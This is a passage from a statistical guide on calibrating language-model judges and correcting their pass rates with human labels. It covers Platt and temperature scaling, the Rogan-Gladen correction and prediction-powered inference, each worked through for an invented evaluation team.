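There is experimental support for using a simple map when labels are very scarce. Afrin and Shihab fitted maps for eight small judge models on eight tasks, using 16 labels from the task in question. Temperature scaling lowered the average Brier score from 0.41 to 0.24 and made it worse in only 9% of cases. Platt scaling lowered it less, by 0.14, and did harm in 12%. Most of the labels came from fixed rules such as matching a known answer, rather than from people, and each test set had only 24 items. Still, the result makes sense. With 16 labels, the benefit of a second parameter may be smaller than the extra noise it brings. With 200 labels and a judge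 that is plainly too generous, the team should use Platt scaling. (Maps borrowed from a different task did harm more often, which is a separate problem.)

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) combines the two approaches. Its method fits a smooth curve, then groups the curve's outputs into bins and gives each bin the average of its outputs. Adding bins requires few extra labels, because the labels only have to determine the curve. Having a fixed set of outputs also makes it possible to test the calibration properly. A smooth curve alone can give nearly every item a different probability, so nobody can observe the approval rate at any one of them, and sorting them into bins for testing hides errors within each bin.

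### How many labels it takes to test a judge

A map must be tested on labels that were not used to fit it. Bin averages, for example, exactly match the observed rates in the 200 labels they were computed from, so their ECE on those labels is zero even if those rates are far from the true ones.

The team could fit the map on 100 labels and test it on the other 100, but with only 20 test labels per bin, even a perfect map would show an ECE of about 6 points by chance. Cross-validation lets the team test on all 200 labels. The team divides them into five groups of 40, fits a map on four groups and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been tested once. It then fits the final map on all 200. Tuning the judge's prompt requires the same separation. Arawjo advises tuning the judge on data that don't overlap with the human-labelled sample, choosing the items for labelling at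 random, and collecting at least 30 labels for each condition.

Thirty labels are enough to identify a very poor judge, but too few to measure a decent judge's accuracy precisely. With 100 good and 100 bad answers, the team can estimate its judge's sensitivity of 0.90 to within about 6 points and its specificity of 0.70 to within 9. Estimating specificity to within 5 points would require 323 bad answers, or about 650 labels if half the answers are bad.

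*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that studies seldom justify the size of their validation samples and often label a convenience sample. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, did better than many. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers, and the judge matched their verdict on 92.67% of them. But all 300 answers came from a single model, and the margin of error rises from about 3 percentage points overall to about 7 for each of the six subsets of 50 answers. The sample could therefore easily miss a judge that is noticeably worse on one kind of question.

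Choosing carefully which items to label can give a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, measured judges by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than differences between raters. They derived a limit on the number of human labels needed to estimate it, and compared seven ways of choosing the items. The best method improved precision by up to 41% relative to random selection. The limit assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, which pass-or-fail labels don't. If a team labels a larger share of some kinds of item than others, it also has to reweight the results to match each kind's true share before computing an approval rate.

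A formal guarantee requires far more labels. Afrin and Shihab devised a test that would reject a borrowed map only when there was 95% confidence that its calibration error exceeded 10 points. The test made no false rejections in simulation, but with 1,024 labels it caught only 13% of the bad maps. They concluded that a small set of labels is better used to fit a new map.

### Are language-model judges calibrated?

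A team can get a confidence figure from a language-model judge by reading its token probabilities, asking it to state a percentage, or running it repeatedly and counting how often each verdict appears. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these methods are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated by one and poorly calibrated by another. Most studies measure confidence that the verdict is correct. For a pass-or-fail judge, this converts easily to a chance of approval, so 90% confidence in a fail becomes a 10% chance.

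Judges are usually too confident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly about half the time. Its ECE was high for all three measures of confidence, at 39 points for stated confidence, 45 for token probabilities and 47 for repeated runs. The strongest models did much better. Qwen3-235B, for example, chose correctly 77% of the time, with an ECE of 12 points for stated confidence.

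In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found smaller errors on a different set of questions with verifiable answers. Across six judges, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 7 to 21 points. Running the judge ten times and taking the majority gave 11 to 26 points, at ten times the cost. On RewardBench, the ECE of stated confidence was only 1 to 8 points, which they attribute to its easier questions. Good calibration on easy questions is weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones, because a judge that always claims 95% confidence is calibrated where it is right 95% of the time but overconfident by 25 points where it is right 70% of the time.

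Their own method was a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. It cut the ECE on the verifiable questions to between 2 and 8 points, so the judges' activations contained better information about their errors than their stated confidence did. But the probe needs access to the model's internals and thousands of labelled examples, and on RewardBench its estimates were too cautious and did worse than stated confidence.

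Token probabilities can be hard to calibrate, or unavailable. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that when GPT-4.1-mini returned its verdict in a structured format, at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999. No calibration map can separate items whose scores are practically identical. On three Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. Some providers, including Anthropic, don't release token probabilities, and OpenAI hides them when its models reason before answering. Stated confidence scores also cluster, though less severely. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which most stated figures were between 80% and 100% and were multiples of 5, which leaves a map only a few distinct values to work with.

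Qi and colleagues instead drew signals from the judge's written reasoning, such as how many of its steps supported the final verdict, and combined them by Platt scaling. With about 370 to 475 human-labelled items per rubric, the ECE was between 2 and 6 points on five of six rubrics. On the sixth it was 11.5 points, although the judge was right 99.6% of the time. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.4 points of the error, so the rest must come from confidence that was too low, although Qi and colleagues call it overconfidence.

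Newer and larger models are generally better at stating probabilities, with exceptions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been at a particular place could answer. This tested answering rather than judging. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores among the models, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent models, was the worst at 0.367. A team can't assume that a new judge model is calibrated because its predecessor was.

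### Corrections designed for judges

The same ideas apply to ratings, where the aim is to predict the human rating rather than a probability of approval. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight-line correction, human rating = α + β × judge's rating, with a neural network that can learn almost any smooth curve. Morandi fitted each method on 100 and on 1,500 pairs of ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, and tested them on 200 more pairs.

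| Method | Pairs used | Average error of a rating |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.74 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.36 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.36 |
| Flexible curve | 100 | 0.34 |
| Flexible curve | 1,500 | 0.32 |

For the straight line, the first 100 pairs halved the error, and the next 1,400 barely reduced it further. Morandi estimates that improvement levels off at roughly 30 to 50 pairs. After that, the remaining error comes from curvature that a line cannot fit. The flexible method kept improving with more pairs, though with 100 it reproduced the overall spread of ratings less well than the line did.

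The data were partly artificial. The "human" ratings came from GPT-4, and Morandi generated the judge's ratings from them with a formula that included a curve no straight line could fit. This design ensured that the flexible method would eventually win, and the figures for that win come from a single run. The finding that the straight line saturates is more secure, because it follows from the mathematics and held across 50 repetitions. For the invented team, 200 labels are ample for a simple correction but probably too few for a flexible one. Morandi suggests that if the slope β is likely to be below about 0.3, the team should fix the judge's prompt instead of correcting its ratings.

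Neither method could help the bilingual judge, because both use only the score. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Bridge, a statistical model that also uses features of the answer. Bridge assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, and that features such as length or formatting also shift the judge's score. To fit the model, the researcher obtains the judge's probability for each possible rating, converts those probabilities into one underlying score, and fits a regression that predicts the human labels from that score and the features. For pass-or-fail labels with no features, this is Platt scaling.

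For the bilingual judge, language is the only extra feature needed. With a slope of about 1.1, adding 0.675 to the log-odds for English answers and subtracting it for Spanish ones gives probabilities of 90% and 30% in English and 70% and 10% in Spanish, which exactly match the rates at which people approve. The team needs labels in both languages to discover this, and must consider language as a possible cause.

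Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on rated answers and pairwise comparisons, using between 20 and 320 human labels. Even without features, the corrected scores were more accurate and better calibrated than the raw ones. The features mainly helped explain how the judges differed from people. All six judges valued longer answers less than people did, contrary to the common belief that judges favour length. On the comparisons, they also undervalued creative answers and overvalued bold text. These are associations, so something else that goes with length may be responsible. The study found no significant differences on technical questions, though that sample was smaller.

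Another problem is that comparisons can finely rank the answers to one question but don't show how they compare with answers to other questions. The best answer to a hard question may be worse than the worst answer to an easy one. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for search results. A language model first compares documents within each query, which gives every document a relative score. It then answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, from whether the topic is related to whether the treatment is thorough. These shared questions make it possible to put scores from different queries on one scale, just as common questions do for two versions of an exam. For each query, the method shifts and stretches the relative scores to best predict the yes-or-no answers, without changing the order of the documents.

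The stretch varied about threefold between queries, so the same difference in relative score could mean very different things. Against the model's own yes-or-no answers, the calibration error fell from 0.371 to 0.017, which shows only that the two kinds of machine judgement agree. The more important test compared the scores with 7,080 grades from 46 people who could not see them, and the error was 0.054. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

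The fitting used no human labels, which makes the result against human grades impressive. The questions put to the annotators were designed to resemble the rubric, which probably helped. If a team's rubric leaves out something its customers care about, the scores could still be consistent from one question to the next but wrong on all of them, and the team would need human labels to find out.

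## Correcting a raw pass rate for the judge's errors

A team that only wants to know what share of a system's answers are good can correct the raw pass rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It doesn't need to adjust the score of each answer, as a calibration map does.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The correction starts from the relationship between the raw rate, p, and the true rate, θ:

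p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For the invented team this is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60. The team knows p and wants θ. Collecting the terms in θ turns the equation into p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J is Youden's J, and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

The team's corrected rate is therefore (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen derived the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill.

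The rearranged equation is linear. This judge would pass 30% of the answers from a system that was always wrong and 90% of those from a system that was always right, so true rates from 0% to 100% correspond to raw pass rates within that 60-point range.

| True rate | Raw rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 points |
| 25% | 45% | +20 points |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | none |
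| 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| 100% | 90% | −10 points |

The raw pass rate overstates the true rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is above 75%. For any judge, the two rates are equal when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)], which here is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Applying the same correction to several systems restores the size of the gaps between their pass rates but can't change their order, because a higher raw pass rate always gives a higher corrected one. A team that only wants to know which of two versions is better doesn't need the correction, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both.

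A team with a fixed target for the true pass rate can also use the equation to convert it into a target for the raw pass rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly converts a limit on the true failure rate into the equivalent limit on the judge's raw failure rate. If the invented team required a true pass rate of 55%, the equivalent raw rate would be 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 63%. The observed 60% is below that, but the converted target is uncertain by about 5 points either way because the team estimated the judge's error rates from 200 labels.

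### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Dividing by J stretches the raw rate back to its proper scale, and it stretches the sampling error too. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance formula from the 1978 paper:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

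Here n is the number of judged items, m₀ the number of labelled items that people rejected and m₁ the number that they approved. With 100 labels of each kind, the three parts for the invented team are:

| Source of uncertainty | Contribution before dividing by J² | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judged answers | 0.24 / 10,000 = 0.000024 | 3% |
| 100 answers people rejected | 0.25 × 0.21 / 100 = 0.000525 | 68% |
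| 100 answers people approved | 0.25 × 0.09 / 100 = 0.000225 | 29% |

The parts add up to 0.000774. Dividing by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00215 and a standard error of 0.046, so the 95% interval is plus or minus 9.1 points. The same 200 labels without the judge gave an interval of plus or minus 6.9 points.

The correction removes the 10-point bias, but the team would still get a more accurate estimate by ignoring the judge. The corrected rate is typically off by 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for the raw rate and 3.5 for the labels alone. A random sample of labels already gives a direct estimate of the true rate, which is the share of answers that people approved. The correction doesn't use this estimate and uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors. Prediction-powered estimates use both kinds of information and do better with the same labels. The corrected rate is about as accurate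 as an estimate from 116 labels alone, and the team would need roughly 350 labels for the correction to match what 200 achieve on their own. Having the judge score more answers hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to plus or minus 8.9 points.

Either group of labels can be the main source of uncertainty in the corrected rate. Edwards and colleagues illustrate the formula with a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance in the corrected rate comes from the estimate of specificity, which is based on 32 people.

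### The interval and the split of the labels

An interval that leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates can be far too narrow. If the invented team treated those rates as exact, it would report plus or minus 1.6 points, and that interval would contain the true rate only about 27% of the time. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested several intervals on about a million simulated data sets. The traditional intervals, most of which treat sensitivity and specificity as known, contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A Bayesian interval and a newer one by Lang and Reiczigel came close to 95%.

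Lee and colleagues adopt the Lang-Reiczigel interval for automated judges, which adjusts the variance formula above slightly to make it safer when labels are few. To calculate it, the invented team adds two imaginary verdicts, one correct and one incorrect, to each group of human labels. It also adds about two imaginary passes and two imaginary fails to the judged items, then recalculates everything. Finally, it shifts the centre slightly and cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. The resulting interval runs from 40.6% to 59.2%.

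Lee and colleagues also ask how to divide a fixed number of labels between approved and rejected items. Their rule is

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

The team first collects a small pilot set, such as 10 items of each kind, to estimate rough error rates, and then uses the rule to allocate the rest. For the invented team, the ratio of rejected to approved items is 0.667 × √3 = 1.15, which gives 107 rejected and 93 approved items. This narrows the interval from 9.1 to 9.0 points.

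The rule can matter more for weak or strong systems, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows whether an item is good or bad until a person has labelled it. Choosing items by the judge's verdict instead would distort the estimates of its error rates. A random draw already gets most of the benefit, since a weak system produces more bad answers. If only 10% of the answers were good, an equal split of 200 labels would give a margin of plus or minus 13.6 points and the rule would give 11.2, but a random draw, with about 180 bad answers and 20 good ones, would give 10.4. The rule does worse than the random draw here because it uses the raw rate of 36% in place of the true rate, which works well only when the judge is very accurate. The rule is more useful when a team assembles a calibration set in advance from items with known labels.

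### How the correction performed in tests

Lee and colleagues also tested the correction, using 200 labels, in the simulation where the interval around this judge's raw rate almost always missed the true rate. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The result also held with 500 labels and for three other combinations of sensitivity and specificity. The simulation was designed to satisfy the method's main assumption, that a judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled items.

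A harder test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and choose the better one. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's errors and the other 90% to test the corrected win rate, and repeated this 100 times. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. Its intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, at roughly plus or minus 9 to 13 points.

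That width matters for rankings because some of the models' true win rates were close. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 differed by only 6.4 points, and Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5-3B by 5.8. Lee and colleagues counted how often each method ranked all six models correctly. In this comparison each model had its own correction, so correcting the scores could change the order.

| Judge | Share of votes used to measure the judge | Right order, raw rates | Right order, corrected rates |
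|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction greatly improved rankings from the first two judges, whose raw rates nearly always gave the wrong order. It made rankings from GPT-4.1 worse, because the raw order was usually right already and the correction mostly added noise. With four times as many labels, the correction improved GPT-4.1's rankings too. A team that wants a ranking should therefore compare the likely bias in the raw rates with the noise the correction would add before applying it.

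The method also works for ratings. Instead of two error rates, the team estimates the probability of each judge rating for each human rating, then solves the resulting equations. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers graded on a six-point scale by a judge that avoided extreme grades. On average, the judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250. A correction based on 200 labels reduced the average to 265, but the corrected count varied about five times as much between runs as the uncorrected count. A longer scale requires more labels because the team needs enough examples of every grade.

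### When human labels alone are better

Lee and colleagues derive the point at which the correction starts to beat labels alone. Suppose the number of judged items is unlimited, so the first part of the variance disappears. A random sample of m labels contains about θm approvals and (1 − θ)m rejections, which simplifies the remaining parts to

[(1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)] / (m × J²)

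The variance of the labels alone is θ(1 − θ)/m. Since m appears in both expressions, it cancels, and the correction wins when

(1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) < J² × θ(1 − θ)

Adding more labels therefore makes both methods more precise without changing which one is better, at least once the sample is reasonably large. For the invented team, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.09, so the labels alone give the more precise estimate. With this judge, that would be true at every true pass rate. To reverse the result at a true pass rate of 50%, the judge's specificity would have to rise from 0.70 to just over 0.80.

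For a symmetric judge, whose sensitivity and specificity both equal its accuracy q, the condition simplifies to q(1 − q) < (2q − 1)² × θ(1 − θ). This is easiest to meet when half the answers are good (θ = 0.5), because the right side is then largest. The condition becomes 4q(1 − q) < (2q − 1)² in that case. Since 4q(1 − q) equals 1 − (2q − 1)², the condition requires (2q − 1)² to exceed one half, so q must exceed about 0.854.

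Even with a judge above that threshold, the correction doesn't always give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. At 90% accuracy, it does so only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. Outside that range, the human labels vary little from item to item, so a small sample is already precise.

Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of answers with human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since the same judge makes fewer errors on easier comparisons.

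The failures on Chatbot Arena may be due as much to the votes as to the judges. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other only a little more than 80% of the time on this kind of comparison. If that holds here, a symmetric judge would have to predict one person's vote better than another person could before the correction was worth using. Newer models may not exceed that limit, but a team could raise it by combining several people's verdicts on each item.

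### When the judge is barely better than chance

If sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, J is zero and the formula divides by zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that no other formula could correct the raw rate, because such a judge passes the same share of good and bad answers, so its pass rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

The problem starts well before J reaches zero. The next table assumes symmetric judges, 10,000 judged answers, a true rate of 50% and 100 labels of each kind.

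| Sensitivity and specificity | Youden's J | Half-width of the 95% interval | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.5 points | 770 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 5.3 points | 340 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 7.2 points | 185 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 9.4 points | 110 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 16 points | 37 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 34 points | 8 |

With the last judge, the team would pay for 200 labels and get the precision of eight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations of such a judge that the Rogan-Gladen interval was about ten times as wide as the best alternatives. The researchers also tried the correction on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They had only about 40 to 50 votes for estimating the two judges' values of J, and the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals contained the true win rate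 every time, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they excluded few possible win rates.

J is itself an estimate. For the invented team, its 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.71, well above 0. Fiedler measured a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the data could not show that the judge was better than chance. The corrected intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low instead of looking for a formula that gives a better number.

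### Corrected rates below 0 or above 100%

The corrected rate is negative when the raw rate is below 1 − specificity, and above 100% when the raw rate exceeds sensitivity. For example, if the invented team's judge passed only 27% of another system's answers, the corrected rate would be (0.27 − 0.30) / 0.60 = −5%.

If the true rate were 5% and the team had 100 labels of each kind, chance alone would make about a quarter of its corrected estimates negative. Flor and colleagues found impossible values in 4% of their simulated data sets, which covered a wide range of true rates. The usual remedy is to replace negative values with 0 and values above 100% with 100%. A Bayesian estimate avoids the problem because it is restricted to possible rates. In the simulated data sets that gave impossible values, it was also less biased than the truncated estimate.

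An impossible value can also mean that the error rates don't apply to the items being judged. Flor and colleagues suggest leaving the raw rate uncorrected until the team has found the cause. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue, the impossible values came from a shortage of labels. For a film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three items, so it could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three of the four corrected rates were negative.

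*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of agent conversations in which a judge flagged no defects, although people confirmed 23. More judging could not fix this failure. When the raw defect rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the specificity. Replacing a negative result with zero would have wrongly suggested that the batch had no defects.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in more favourable conditions. A classifier looked for similar comments among 65,704 pairs from reviews of 82 papers. Its sensitivity was 61/70, or 0.871, and its specificity was 91/94, or 0.968, so J was about 0.84. The study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the raw rate was below 3.2%. It calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on randomly redrawn data. Each of the 10,000 rounds redrew both the papers and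 the two error rates, so the interval accounted for the dependence between pairs from the same paper.

### When the error rates are known only within bounds

A team may have only a rough idea of its judge's error rates, perhaps from earlier work. Suppose the invented team knew only that sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.65 and 0.75. Putting these extremes into the formula gives corrected rates from 42% to 58%. Having the judge score more answers would not narrow this range.

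Human labels can narrow it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines them with bounds on the judge's error rates. Within those bounds, the method looks for the true pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the data most probable, including the human labels and the judge's verdicts on unlabelled items. It therefore uses the share of labelled items that people approved, which the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. The bounds prevent a small, unlucky sample from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates.

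By default, the bounds come from 75% credible intervals calculated from the same human labels. For the invented team, the intervals would be about 0.86 to 0.93 for sensitivity and 0.64 to 0.75 for specificity. They narrow as the team collects more labels.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a language model. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that did not divide the items into groups, which is about the reduction that roughly 10% more labels would give. A version that grouped the items into three levels of judge confidence and set separate bounds for each lowered the error by up to about 23% on the first task and 30% on the second. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

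Bounds that exclude the true error rates introduce a bias that more data can't remove. If the team fixed specificity at 0.75 when it was 0.70, the simple correction would converge to 54% instead of 50%, however many answers the judge scored. Shen and colleagues show that slightly wrong values can still improve the estimate in a small sample, where they reduce the variance by more than they add in squared bias. With enough labels, the method without bounds becomes more accurate. Their proof covers error rates fixed in advance, but their experiments took the bounds from the labels being analysed, so the evidence for that version is only empirical.

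## Combining many automated scores with a few human labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction gave the hypothetical team a wider interval than its 200 human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues named in *Science* in 2023, combines the same data differently and gives an interval of plus or minus 5.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the human labels alone.

### Building the estimate

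Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, for the judge and for people alike. The team then takes three steps:

1. Average the judge's verdicts over all 10,000 answers. The judge passed 6,000, so the average is 60%.
2. On the 200 labelled answers, subtract each human label from the judge's verdict and average the differences. In a typical sample the judge wrongly passes 30 answers (+1 each) and wrongly fails 10 (−1 each), so its average error is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 points.
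3. Subtract the average error from the average verdict. The estimate is 60% − 10% = 50%.

Nothing in these steps requires the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so they work equally well for ratings and probability scores.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the second step. The judge's error is +1 on 15% of answers, −1 on 5% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19. Dividing by 200 labels gives 0.00095. Averaging the 10,000 verdicts, which have a variance of 0.24, adds 0.24 / 10,000 = 0.000024. The standard error is therefore √0.000974 = 0.031, which gives an interval of plus or minus 6.1 points. This is narrower than the interval from the labels alone because the judge's errors vary less (a variance of 0.19) than the human labels do (0.25).

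### Why the estimate is unbiased

If people label a random sample, the judge's average error in that sample is, on average, its bias over all the answers. The estimate subtracts this error from the judge's pass rate, so its expected value is p − (p − θ) = θ, where p is the judge's expected pass rate and θ is the true rate. A poor judge can therefore make the estimate imprecise, but not biased. For example, if the true rate is 50%, a program that passed every answer would have a pass rate of 100% and an average error of about 50 points, so the estimate would still be about 50%.

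The argument depends on the sample being random. Suppose the team had people label only answers that the judge failed, perhaps to look for unfair fails. Every disagreement would then be a wrong fail, and these wrong fails would make up 12.5% of the sample. The formula would add 12.5 points to the raw rate and give 72.5%.

A team comparing two systems can also bias the comparison by applying the same correction to both. Suppose the judge overstates system A's pass rate by 10 points and system B's by 2, and the team pools equal numbers of labels from each. The team would subtract 6 points from both, and the estimated gap between them would still be off by 8 points. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that collecting more labels doesn't reduce this bias. The team has to calculate a separate correction for each system.

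### Two older versions of the idea

Mozer mainly argues that the method is much older than its name. The formula is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976. They had cheap information about everyone in a population, such as administrative records, and expensive answers from a sample. They predicted everyone's answer from the records, then corrected the average prediction by the average error in the sample. In automated evaluation, the judge's verdict is used as the prediction.

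People who run computer simulations use a closely related method called control variates. To estimate an unknown average, they also measure a related quantity whose average they already know. If the related quantity's average in their sample is higher than its known average, their estimate of the unknown average is probably too high as well, so they lower it. Here the known average is the judge's pass rate, since the judge has scored every answer.

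The method needs no labels beyond those a careful team already collects. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, researchers usually have people label a sample to validate the judge, then discard those labels and report the judge's scores. A team can instead use those labels in the final estimate if it chose the labeled items at random.

### How much weight to give the judge

The estimate can also start from the human labels:

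estimate = share of labelled answers approved + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the estimate above, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that chooses λ from the data to minimize the variance.

The best weight is usually below 1 because each extra pass from the judge brings, on average, less than one extra human approval. Suppose the judge passes 60% of all answers but 128 of the 200 labelled ones, or 64%. The labelled sample is then probably a little better than the population. People approve about 75% of the answers the judge passes and 12.5% of those it fails, so they would approve about 96 + 9 = 105 of this sample, or 52.5%. Each extra pass in the sample adds only 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 of an approval, so the 4-point surplus in the judge's pass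 rate accounts for a 2.5-point surplus in the human approval rate. Subtracting 2.5 points gives 50%, while full weight would subtract all 4 points and give 48.5%.

The general result takes a little algebra. Write Y for the human label, F for the judge's verdict and n for the number of labels, and ignore the small uncertainty in the judge's overall pass rate. The variance of the estimate is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F)] / n

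This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F). For the invented team the covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the best weight is 0.15 / 0.24 = 0.625. Putting that weight back into the formula gives

variance = Var(Y) × (1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human label. The human labels alone have a variance of Var(Y) / n, so the effective number of labels is n / (1 − r²). Here r is about 0.61 and r² is 0.375, so 200 labels do the work of 200 / 0.625 = 320. (That 0.625 is 1 − r², and it equals the best weight only by coincidence.) Equivalently, the team could match the precision of 200 labels with 125, a saving of 37.5%, which is r² itself.

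For a pass-or-fail judge, r² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)], where J is Youden's J, so r² changes with the base rate θ even if the judge's error rates don't. If 90% of the answers were good, agreement would be higher but r² would fall to 0.24, and combining the 200 labels with the judge's scores would give only the precision of about 260 labels alone. The best weight for the judge's scores would fall to 0.40. Giving them full weight would then be worse than ignoring them, because the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 150 labels.

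Arawjo suggests using a judge only if its r² is at least 0.4, and regards a judge with an r² below 0.2 as too poor to use. By the formula, the effective number of labels is 1.67 times the actual number at an r² of 0.4, and 1.25 times at 0.2. The invented judge's r² is just under 0.4, but a team that pays specialists for its labels would probably still value the equivalent of 120 more.

### Why it beats the Rogan-Gladen correction

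Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches and proved that, for pass-or-fail labels, the tuned estimate has the smallest variance that any well-behaved method can reach in large samples. The full-weight estimate has the next smallest variance, and the Rogan-Gladen correction has the largest of the three.

The reason is that, when people label a random sample, the Rogan-Gladen formula is algebraically the same as the weighted estimate above with λ = 1/J. The invented team's three estimates and the estimate from the labels alone therefore differ only in the weight λ.

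| Method | Weight on the judge | Half-width of the 95% interval | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 6.9 points | 200 |
| Tuned estimate | 0.625 | 5.5 points | 316 |
| Full-weight estimate | 1 | 6.1 points | 257 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.67 | 9.1 points | 116 |

(The tuned figure is 316 instead of 320 because the judge scored 10,000 answers and not an unlimited number.)

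For any judge better than chance, the best weight is at most 1 and the Rogan-Gladen weight, 1/J, is at least 1. The variance rises as the weight moves above its best value, so the Rogan-Gladen correction can't be more precise than the full-weight estimate. When J is small, the Rogan-Gladen weight becomes very large while the best weight approaches zero. The correction is more precise than human labels alone only when r² exceeds 0.5. At r² = 0.5, the tuned estimate already doubles the effective number of labels.

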